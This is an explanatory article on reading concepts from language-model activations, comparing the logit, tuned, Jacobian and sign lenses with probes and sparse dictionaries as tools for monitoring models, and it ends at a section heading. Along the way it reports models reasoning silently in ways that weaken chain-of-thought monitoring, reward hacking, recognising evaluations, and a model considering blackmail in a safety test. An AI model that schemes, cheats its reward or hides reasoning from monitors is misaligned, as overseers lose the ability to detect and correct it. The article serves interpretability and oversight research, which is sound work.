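# Reading concepts from a language model's activations: lenses built from weights compared with trained probes and sparse dictionaries

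## What activations contain and where a reader gets its directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works in stages called layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for every piece of the text. Activations contain much information that never reaches the model's output, such as the grammar of a sentence, the people and places in it, the intermediate results of a sum, and sometimes an assessment of the model's situation. A *reader* is any tool that turns an activation into a statement about its content. Lenses translate an activation into words from the model's vocabulary. Probes are small classifiers that learn to recognise a concept from labelled examples, and sparse dictionaries are large sets of patterns learned from unlabelled activations.

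A reader can find concepts in a model's activations that don't appear in its output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to copy out a sentence about an old painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2. The model's output contained no arithmetic. But when they applied a lens to the activations partway through the word "crookedly", it gave "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and only the next piece of the word at the last few layers.

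Safety teams have so far relied on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act, which is simpler than reading activations. That text is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

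One of these properties is how little a model can do without writing its steps down. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. An outside estimate, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a figure of probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. This estimate is rough because the model came close to exhausting the test suite. The same team's median forecast, from data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

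OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better also reason better without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. It calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would perform. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic concludes that tools that inspect activations directly become more urgent if more of the thinking goes unwritten.

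### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Sonnet 4.5, for example, splits "crookedly" into tokens that include "ook" and "edly". The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. The vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the *residual stream*.

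Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from other token positions, which is how the vector at "plays" can come to carry something about "Miles Davis" earlier in the sentence. The other components, MLP blocks (small neural networks inside each layer), transform the vector where it stands. In the simplified notation of Northeastern's *Week 1*, a set of university course notes, layer 1 does this:

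$$x_1 = x_0 + \text{attention}_1(x_0) + \text{MLP}_1(x_0)$$

and each later layer does the same to the result of the one before it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector, which mostly means rescaling it, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the multiplication gives each token a score, called its *logit*. The model then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

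Because each layer adds to the stream, a vector from halfway up has the same number of dimensions as the final one, so the model's last decoding step can be applied to it early. In Northeastern's example, the prompt is "Miles Davis plays the", and decoding at successive depths gives "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet".

### Concepts as directions

A token's logit is the dot product of the activation and the token's row, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, (2, 1, −1), and the row for "trumpet" were (1, 0, −1). The logit would be 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. If the row for "carrot" were (0, 1, 1), its logit would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. The dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are at right angles. The model's last step therefore measures how far the activation extends along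 each token's direction.

Most work on readers assumes that something similar holds in the middle layers, for concepts as well as for tokens. A concept such as "this is a bridge" or "this request is dangerous" would correspond to a direction in activation space, and the dot product with that direction would measure how strongly the concept is present. There is decent evidence that this often works. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe a direction Anthropic found for the Golden Gate Bridge, which researchers manipulated to make a chatbot mention the bridge in all its responses. They also cite older findings that a linear transformation can recover a word's part of speech from its vector.

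On the usual account, a neuron (a single entry of the vector) tends to respond to many concepts, so a direction that combines many neurons is a better candidate for a single concept. Still, not every concept may have its own direction. A large dot product also doesn't show that the model uses the information, which a faithful reading would require.

### Where the directions come from

Readers look more different than they are. Take any lens that first moves an activation $h$ through some matrix $M$ and then applies the unembedding matrix. Leaving normalisation aside, its score for a token with unembedding row $w$ is

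$$w \cdot (M h) = (M^{\top} w) \cdot h$$

The right-hand side is a dot product of the original activation with a new direction, $M^{\top} w$. A lens is therefore a set of directions, one per vocabulary token, and lenses differ in their choice of $M$. The logit lens leaves the activation unchanged. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, sets $M$ to the average linear effect of a layer on the final layer. The common form of probe, logistic regression, has a single direction and a threshold. A sparse dictionary takes dot products with many thousands of directions and keeps the few largest. In practice, these tools differ in what someone needs to find the directions.

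| Reader | Needs, beyond the model's weights | Source of its directions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Rows of the unembedding matrix |
| Head lens | Examples for choosing attention heads | The same rows, carried back through the chosen heads' weights |
| Jacobian lens | Unlabelled text for averaging gradients | The same rows, carried back through the average effect of later layers |
| Tuned lens | Unlabelled text and a training run | The same rows, carried back through a learned map |
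| Sparse dictionary | Unlabelled text and a training run | A search for directions of which a few can rebuild each activation |
| Probe | Labelled examples of the concept | A search for the direction that best separates the labels |

Only the logit lens is built entirely from weights, though people often describe lenses in general that way to contrast them with probes and dictionaries. The J-lens depends on text as well as weights. It uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that records how much each number in the final vector would shift if each number in the activation changed slightly. The table differs from prompt to prompt, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over one thousand prompts that resemble the model's training text. They use no labels and optimise nothing.

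The choice of text used to fit a Jacobian lens can matter more than the amount. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicates the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, reports that the lens seems to work well when fitted on 10 prompts of 128 tokens. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted lenses on text in different languages and applied them to identical activations. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token on every prompt, while refitting a lens on fresh text in the same language changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the disagreement between English and German lenses reached 87%.

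These figures are for single layers, so they show how large the effect can get, not its usual size. The lenses also agreed in part. He and colleagues broke each token's score into features that related tokens share, and at one layer the same feature dominated the top scores of both the English and German lenses on 81% of prompts for Qwen. Changing the corpus seems to affect the concept a lens finds much less than the word for it. A reader who sees English words in a lens should therefore check what text was used to build it before concluding that the model works in English.

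Later versions are derived less directly from the model's weights. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a J++ lens that sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, but training helps determine it. The tuned lens, an older method, is learned entirely through training. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, fit a map at each layer so that the decoded result matches the model's final logits as closely as possible. The J-lens targets causal effects instead. A lens fitted to the final output may miss the intermediate steps that lead to it.

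How a direction gets its name also depends on where it comes from. A lens direction is named by its token, which is convenient but coarse. He and colleagues point out that the token "bug" has a single row in the unembedding matrix, whether the text is about insects or software. A concept that takes several tokens to write has no row. Dictionary directions start without names, and there are far too many for people to describe, so another language model usually looks at the texts that produce high values for each direction and describes what they have in common. A probe takes its name from the labels it was trained on, and someone has to create those labels before it can be trained. The Bau Lab's teaching notes give this limitation as a reason for using lenses.

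### Watching for a concept and asking what is there

Readers are used for detection and discovery, and a tool that is good at one may be poor at the other. Peng and colleagues distinguish the two by the role of the concept, which is an input to detection and an output of discovery. In detection, someone has decided in advance what to look for and wants to know whether it is present. In discovery, nobody knows what the activation holds, so the tool has to supply candidates.

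Probes are well suited to detection. The interpretability company Goodfire, for instance, built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating on the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents them as detectors that can run in real time. Sparse dictionaries have done less well at detection. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using a dictionary's output did not beat classifiers using the raw activations. They explain, probably correctly, that a dictionary rebuilds the activation imperfectly, so some information is lost before the classifier starts.

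The J-lens has the advantage over trained probes in discovery, because probes can miss a concept that nobody thought to train one for. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens gave "halfway" and "done" as the count went on, though neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests it sometimes gave "fake" and "fictional", which the researchers interpreted as the model recognizing that the scenario was an evaluation. They did not have to specify any of these words beforehand. The J-lens can also be used for detection, since each of its directions works as a probe for its token without labeled data.

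An open reading still misses much of what an activation contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied one ("unacceptable"), but no word like "adjective" appeared in the lens. When they used the same passage but asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" or a related word appeared at three positions. The grammatical information must have been there both times, because the model got the word right. A probe for parts of speech would presumably have found it in both cases. More generally, a small set of J-lens directions never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's variance. A word's absence from a lens readout is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing from the model.

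### Scoring a detector

One advantage of detection is that we can score it. A detector gives each case a number and raises an alarm when that number is above a threshold chosen by whoever runs it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that score above the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

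Suppose two detectors each score ten harmful and ten harmless conversations. Detector A ranks nine harmful conversations above all the harmless ones and the tenth below them all. It orders 90 of the 100 harmful-harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.90. Detector B ranks one harmless conversation first, then all ten harmful ones, then the other nine harmless ones. It also orders 90 pairs correctly and has the same AUROC. But detector A can catch nine of the ten harmful conversations with no false alarms, while detector B can't catch any without also flagging the top-ranked harmless one, which is a false-positive rate of 10%. On a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms daily.

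Ten harmless cases are also far too few to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low. A detector with a true rate of 10% would produce no false alarms in ten cases about a third of the time.

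## Reading a layer with the model's output weights: the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest reader, and most other lenses are attempts to repair it. To use it, someone picks a layer and a token position, takes the activation $h$ found there, and runs the decoding steps that the model normally applies only after its last layer:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here norm is the final normalisation, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. The resulting probabilities rank every token in the vocabulary. People usually repeat this for every layer and position and show the results in a grid, where each cell contains the top token and is coloured by its probability or rank. Each cell takes one extra multiplication by $W_U$.

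*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, presents each cell as what the model would predict if it had to produce its output at that layer. This describes the calculation adequately, but the model doesn't produce its output there, and its later layers may use the activation quite differently.

### Why late layers decode better than early ones

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the final vector is the activation at layer $\ell$ plus every update that comes after it, and the model's real logits are

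$$W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L)$$

where $u_k$ is the update from layer $k$ and $L$ is the last layer. As Belrose and colleagues point out, the logit lens amounts to setting all of those updates to zero. Near the top of the model few of them are left, so dropping them changes little. Near the bottom, they are most of what the model does.

In the three-number example from earlier, the final activation (2, 1, −1) gave "trumpet" a logit of 3 and "carrot" a logit of 0. Suppose the activation halfway through the model was (0.5, 1, 0) and later layers added (1.5, 0, −1). The lens applied to the halfway activation gives "trumpet" a score of 0.5 and "carrot" a score of 1, so its top token is "carrot". But the model may not have represented carrots at all. The second number might record that the sentence is in the present tense, but the lens can only output vocabulary tokens.

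The logit lens can work because a layer that adds a small update to the residual stream leaves its coordinates mostly unchanged. But nothing in training forces the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the unembedding matrix, and the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software notes that representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the residual stream reaches token coordinates only very late. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), direct decoding in the middle layers had an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08. A learned linear correction raised it to between 0.30 and 0.36 by recovering information that was present in other coordinates.

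### What went wrong after GPT-2

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2. The decoded distributions converged fairly steadily on the model's final answer. But a year later nostalgebraist found that the method extracted little from another family of models, GPT-Neo, and tried keeping the model's last layer as part of the decoder, which only partly helped. Belrose and colleagues tried this extended version on GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

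The plain lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M, where its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. A user can spot that error, but bias is harder to notice because the words look reasonable. To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over a large body of text, then did the same for the model's final output. An unbiased lens would give matching averages. They compared the two averages using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On GPT-Neo-2.7B it was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, it was 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family.

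Some tokens therefore score too high at a given layer regardless of the text. Before interpreting a suspicious word, a user should check how often it tops the list at that layer on ordinary text. The bias also makes part of the change from layer to layer the same for every text, so the grid is not a reliable record of a model revising its beliefs.

Belrose and colleagues attributed some of the logit lens's problems to drift, meaning that activations change in structure from layer to layer. They compared which entries of the activation vary, and which vary together, at different layers of Pythia 12B. These patterns matched less when the layers were further apart. A few entries also had enormous variance at some layers but not at others. A decoder built for the last layer can easily decode activations with these differences incorrectly.

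### The tuned lens

Their repair, the tuned lens, inserts one trained map per layer before the usual decoding:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell))$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training starts from the identity map, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and fitted a full set of maps in under an hour on a server with eight GPUs.

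The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better on every model tested. It also depended on roughly the same information as the model. At one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that most affected the lens's output when removed also tended to most affect the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89). Lenses fitted to LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, as lenses fitted to Vicuna itself. This is useful for inspecting many versions of one model.

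The same researchers tested the tuned lens as a detector of prompt injection, an attack that inserts text into a prompt to make the model ignore its instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks with and without the attack, recorded the probability of each answer at every layer, and flagged prompts where these probabilities changed across layers in an unusual way. The tuned lens reached an AUROC of 0.98 or more on five tasks, mostly those where the attack had destroyed the model's accuracy. The logit lens did worse on most of them. But a much simpler baseline, which measures how far a middle-layer activation lies from normal ones, matched the tuned lens on those five tasks and was clearly worse on only one of the nine, so decoding the activations into words added very little to detection.

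*Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of models that compute while writing meaningless filler tokens, raises the objection mentioned earlier, that fitting a lens to the final output biases it against intermediate values. Suppose a model works out 3² − 2 and answers "seven". At the layer where it holds nine, training pushes the lens to give "seven" instead of "nine" if a linear map can predict "seven" from that layer's activations. An observer would then see the answer but miss the intermediate step.

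This is inferred from how the lens learns rather than measured, and one result from Belrose and colleagues suggests that the skipping has limits. They gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing wrongly answered examples. Under the tuned lens, accuracy peaked at about 0.4 to 0.45 at an early layer, then fell to chance at the last one. A lens that copied the final output could not have shown the better answers at the early layer. Still, those were candidate answers to the question, which the tuned lens learns to decode. The objection seems right in the harder case of an intermediate value that the model never outputs.

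The plain logit lens can sometimes find intermediate values in a hidden calculation. *Reading Between the Dots* used it to recover part of the calculation on tasks whose intermediate step was a single number, chemical element or city. These cases are favourable because the step has a name in the model's vocabulary and nobody had trained the model to hide it.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

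At middle layers, the top of a logit-lens list often consists of words like "not" and "more", which would fit almost any sentence. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, keeps the lens and removes these words by subtraction:

1. Run the model on two closely matched prompts and record the activation at the same position in each.
2. Subtract the second activation from the first.
3. Multiply the difference by the unembedding matrix, leaving out the normalisation.
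4. Read both ends of the list. The highest scores belong to the first prompt and the lowest to the second.

Since $W_U(h_1 - h_2) = W_U h_1 - W_U h_2$, each token's score is the difference between its raw logits on the two prompts, so a token with the same logit on both scores zero.

Tuomi's main example compares "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. At the last word, the ordinary logit lens gives "not", "made" and "more" for both prompts. The difference between the two prompts gives "delicious" and "flavor" at one end of the ranking and "grooming", "Paw" and "Bark" at the other.

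Tuomi then tested where the food meaning is represented by replacing single activations in the hot-dog run with their values from the cold-dog run. Replacing the activation at "dog" in layer 2 cut the probability of a food word coming next from 0.16 to zero, but by layer 20 the same replacement hardly mattered. The pattern was reversed at "was", so the meaning starts at "dog" and later layers move it to "was".

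A contrastive reading shows how two activations differ, but the user has to test separately which differences affect the prediction. The hot-dog and cold-dog activations also differ along a direction for temperature, yet pushing the cold-dog activation along that direction did not change its prediction. Pushing it towards "edible" and away from "pet" at the same time raised the share of food words, relative to animal words, from 0 to 0.98.

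The prompts have to match very closely. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of one prompt moved the best food word from rank 3 to rank 12 at layer 20, because the first token has an unusually large activation and any difference there outweighs the rest. When one prompt ended in "boring" and the other in "dull", word endings ranked above the intended contrast until the last few layers. The examples are the most illustrative of several hundred readings, all from hand-built pairs, so they show what the method can do but not how often it works.

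Even a good pair can miss a concept. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest-ranked food token at "dog" was only 60th. Averaging the difference over five comparison phrases ("cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog") raised it to 20th. A probe trained on food and animal nouns classified the same activation as food with near certainty.

A more practical use would be to distinguish when a model is recalling a fact from when it is making one up. Phi-2 confidently completes a sentence about what Nikola Tesla invented, and does the same for a made-up inventor, Ludvig von Vogelkirche. In the difference between the two prompts' activations, the Tesla end gives "alternating" and "electric", while the Vogelkirche end gives only pieces of the name. The pattern held when Tuomi used made-up names of the same length as the real ones. This could become a check for hallucination, but a handful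 of pairs is too few to estimate an error rate, and the method needs a suitable comparison for every claim.

The exact words that come top are weak evidence. Tuomi read four contrasts in five copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random starting weights. The top ten tokens barely overlapped between copies (0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical lists), but in all 20 cases the difference raised words for the right concept above words for its opposite. Choosing words for the concept and its opposite beforehand and measuring the gap between them is safer than interpreting whichever tokens come top.

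### Comparing signs at the same depth

The lenses so far all end at the unembedding matrix. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, avoid it with a Sign Lens, which compares an activation with reference activations from the same layer:

1. Run every vocabulary token through the model on its own, after a marker that opens the text.
2. At each layer, record only whether each entry of the activation is positive or negative. This gives one stored sign pattern per token per layer.
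3. Take the signs of the activation under study and rank the tokens by the share of entries whose signs match.

An activation with signs (+, +, −) would match a stored pattern of (+, −, −) on two of three entries, though real patterns have thousands of entries. The comparison needs no correction for drift because the activation and the stored pattern come from the same depth.

The Sign Lens keeps only the signs of an activation's entries, discarding their sizes, and decodes the result as usual. When this was done to the final activation, the model's top token stayed in the top five 56% to 94% of the time, depending on the model. Shuffling the signs reduced this to zero. On the prompt "the capital of France is", the Sign Lens showed the type of answer in Mistral 7B long before it singled out "Paris". It gave "capital", "city" and "currency" at 12% of the model's depth and "London", "Madrid"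 and "Paris" at 38%, but "Paris" was clearly ahead only at about 75%.

Nalagatla and colleagues used this readability in early layers to build a guardrail that checks a prompt before the model replies. They described harm with a few words for weapons and violence, found the vector entries where those words have the same sign, and scored each prompt by how well its last token matched those signs. Across eight models, they report AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 within the first 12% of layers. On harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a request to kill a runaway process, seven of the eight models reached 0.86 to 0.95 within the first 19% of layers.

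These figures are weaker than they look because each group had only ten prompts and the ranges come from the best layer up to the stated depth. At the 12% mark itself, the scores for harmful against ordinary prompts run from 0.81 to 0.99. Someone deploying the guardrail would have to choose the layer in advance, and ten harmless prompts are too few to estimate the false-positive rate usefully.

A test on RealToxicityPrompts, a public benchmark, gives better evidence about the signs. A simple count over the sign patterns peaked at AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.93, while a probe trained on the full activations reached 0.91 to 0.95. This supports the claim that signs carry most of the toxicity information. Because both methods used the benchmark's labels, it doesn't support the claim that a guardrail can work without labels.

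The correctness monitor scores each answer in a list of candidates at a late layer and treats the gap between the top two scores as confidence. This gap separated right from wrong readings with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.98, and keeping the more confident half of the prompts raised accuracy from 0.67–0.80 to 0.85–1.00. But the models answered 95% to 100% of these prompts correctly, so nearly all the errors came from the lens. The monitor estimates when to trust a Sign Lens reading, and Nalagatla and colleagues state that it doesn't detect hallucination. It needs the list of candidates because an open search of the vocabulary often misses the exact answer.

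### Choosing a layer, a position and a word

A finding from any of these lenses can be an artifact of the user's choices, such as which layer to read. Early layers tend to produce noise or repeat the input, and the last layers mostly produce the next token. In between, *PatchLens* warns, a token that ranks first at layer 10 may have disappeared by the last layer, and information that the model depends on may never rank first. Trying many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies whether AI agents that yield to a majority still hold their original premise, addresses this by choosing a range of layers in advance and averaging over them.

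Token position matters because the vector at each position helps predict both the next token and later ones. Tuomi compared "The capital of Japan" with "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", where both prompts continue with "is", the difference between their vectors gave words about places and words about money. At "is", it gave the names of cities and currencies. A user looking for the question the model is working on, rather than its answer, would need the earlier position.

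A reader can look at the top of the list or follow one word, but a top rank can mean very little. In a forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a constant term in the decoding step correlated at 0.66 with how common each token is. Removing it moved the logit lens's rank at the first layer from 43 to 910, so much of the apparent success there came from word frequency. Some tokens also have longer rows in the unembedding matrix, which raises their scores. Tuomi requires the squared cosine between the vector and a token's direction to exceed about $2\ln(2V)/d$, where $V$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the dimension of the activations. This is roughly the best match expected by chance. The threshold for Phi-2 is 0.89%, but "fried" topped the list at "dog" in layer 5 with only 0.6%.

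Following one word avoids reading meaning into a list, but the user has to know the word in advance and needs something to compare its score with. *LLM Microscope* (2025) records the token's rank as well as its probability, because 0.01 may be the highest probability on the list when the context leaves many continuations open. *Silent Dissent* looks up the first token of each content word in a name, takes the best rank among them, and counts a hit if that rank is in the top 100. It then subtracts the hit rate for a control name, which shows how often an unrelated name would pass the same test.

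A low score may also reflect how the model learned the concept. *How to train your model organism* (2026) applied the logit lens to 19 models with implanted quirks. Words related to the quirk were easier to find in models trained on pairs of better and worse answers than in models trained to imitate example answers. An auditor who validates the lens on the first kind of model could overestimate how likely the lens is to find a similar quirk in the second.

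## Correcting for later layers: the Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores what later layers do to an activation, while the tuned lens is trained to predict it. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, replaces the later layers with an average of their derivatives.

### Fitting and applying the lens

Fitting the lens takes the model's weights and some ordinary text, in this case one thousand prompts of 128 tokens. For each prompt:

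1. Run the model and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry of the final vector and add up its values over all positions. Backpropagate from this sum, as in training, to find its derivative with respect to every stored activation.
3. Average the derivatives over the positions of those activations. This gives one row of a matrix for each layer.
4. Repeat for every other entry of the final vector to fill in the remaining rows.

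Averaging the matrices over all prompts gives one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. Positions before $t$ contribute nothing because a token can't affect the text before it. The procedure sums over $t'$ instead of averaging, as the formula does, but this changes only the scale of the matrix.

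To read an activation $h$ at layer $\ell$, someone multiplies it by the matrix and then decodes it as usual:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the logit lens. In practice, $J_\ell$ approaches the identity near the model's final layers, so the two lenses agree there.

The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the penultimate layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noise, perhaps because that layer mostly refines the next-token prediction. Other choices, such as taking medians instead of means, made little difference.

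### A two-number example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$. The unembedding row for "Paris" is (1, 0), the row for "France" is (0, 1), and there is no normalisation. The logit lens gives "Paris" a score of 2 and "France" a score of 1, so "Paris" comes first.

Now suppose that the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (1, 2)$$

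The J-lens gives "Paris" a score of 1 and "France" a score of 2, so "France" comes first. At this layer the model stores France in the first number, and later layers move it to the second, where the unembedding matrix reads it. The logit lens gets the wrong word because it uses the final layer's coordinates before that move has happened.

The same score can be computed as a dot product with a direction at the original layer. The "France" row of $W_U$ is (0, 1), and multiplying it by $J$ gives (1, 0), the "France" row of $W_U J$. The dot product of this row with $h$ is 2. The direction is the same for every activation at that layer, so a single word's score can be read like a probe's.

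Normalisation complicates this slightly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows that, for the common type of normalisation, part of it can be included in the fixed direction. The rest divides every token's score by the same number, which doesn't change the order of the tokens. But that number differs between activations, so raw dot products from two activations aren't strictly comparable, and a monitor with a fixed threshold needs to account for this.

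### What the averaging does

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Suppose that strengthening the idea of France in an activation raises the score of "France" by 1 on each of ten prompts. On each prompt it also raises a different related word that fits the text, such as "Paris" or "euro", by 3. The related word rises more than "France" on any single prompt, but in the average over all ten, "France" still rises by 1 and each related word by only 0.3.

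Averaging over later positions matters because models often compute information before they use it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in his part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the words "plays the sport of" appear. "Basketball" is an unlikely next token at that point but a plausible later one. Versions of the J-lens that count only the effect on the current position scored just slightly better than the logit lens, so Nanda attributes most of the measured improvement to the later positions.

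Nanda also explains why derivatives might work better than the tuned lens's fitted map. If an earlier layer represents basketball, for example, the fitted map predicts what the final layer will contain, including whatever the later layers usually go on to compute. A derivative leaves out that further computation because it describes a change too small to set it off.

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun and numbered its layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave only word fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and never ranked "Mars" first, so it skipped the intermediate step, as its critics had predicted.

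### Limits of the readings

In roughly the first third of the model, the J-lens gives mostly noise. In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful words begin to appear at about layer 38, and from about layer 92 the lens mostly gives the next token. The layers in between are therefore the most useful for finding unspoken reasoning, though some readings there make no sense and others are next-token predictions. Gurnee and colleagues chose these boundaries from statistics of the readings, so the boundaries may differ in other models.

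The lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. When Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail in a safety test, the lens produced "black" and "ext", and a reader had to guess the rest. What the lens can reveal therefore depends on the model's vocabulary. In Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, Nanda and two students found single tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" on lines of unclear genre, such as verse that could pass for prose. They suspect that English-centred models represent something similar but have no single token for it.

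A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to several. Some of the words may not be separate thoughts. For example, when the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens gave "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

A prompt's wording can also make a word appear in the lens output. In tests where the model copied an unrelated sentence, just mentioning a concept beforehand brought it to the top of the lens output on most trials, almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it. So if a prompt mentions bombs, an auditor who sees "bomb" in the lens output has only weak evidence of a plan.

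### Replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

The forum user who made the earlier finding about word frequency was trying to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2, but failed. The main test used 60 prompts and compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. A coding error seems unlikely, because the implementation matched the logit lens exactly when $J$ was the identity and its derivatives matched numerical estimates.

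But predicting the next token is the wrong test for this lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens also predicts the next token less well than the logit lens through most of Sonnet 4.5. They consider this an advantage because a lens that predicts the output can hide the steps that lead to it.

A second test, which is harder to dismiss, measured the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five places ahead, where averaging over later positions should help the J-lens. At one layer of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave those tokens probabilities roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower than the logit lens did. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was larger for more distant tokens than for the nearest one. However, both models are tiny by current standards and belong to a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Neither test measured whether the lenses can reveal an intermediate step that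 the model doesn't write out. The results are a good reason not to use the J-lens to read predictions from small models.

In the same work, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$ made the J-lens appear to win at 7 of 11 layers, but this was an artefact. Only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas. The surviving entries came from dimensions of GPT-2 that are known to have enormous values on any text.

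Nanda and the same students had more success with Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted a lens on 25 prompts and skipped the first four tokens of each, where activations are unusually large. Skipping the first 32 tokens had also helped on GPT-2. It improved the J-lens's typical rank at early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, though the J-lens still did worse in the comparison.

On Qwen, the lens showed the English concept behind a foreign-language prompt and the intended word behind a typo. Telling the model to hold a concept in mind had a moderate effect on the readings. The tests on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model. The layers also divided less cleanly, into four or five overlapping bands compared with three in Sonnet 4.5.

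The test on two-step factual questions was inconclusive. The team tried to change the model's answer by swapping the intermediate concept's direction for another concept's, which tests whether the model uses that direction. Swapping the final answer's direction worked better, possibly because pairs such as France and Paris have similar directions. Nanda expects the J-lens to miss things and give many false positives, and recommends using it to suggest hypotheses and checking them with other methods.

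### A mathematical account of the average

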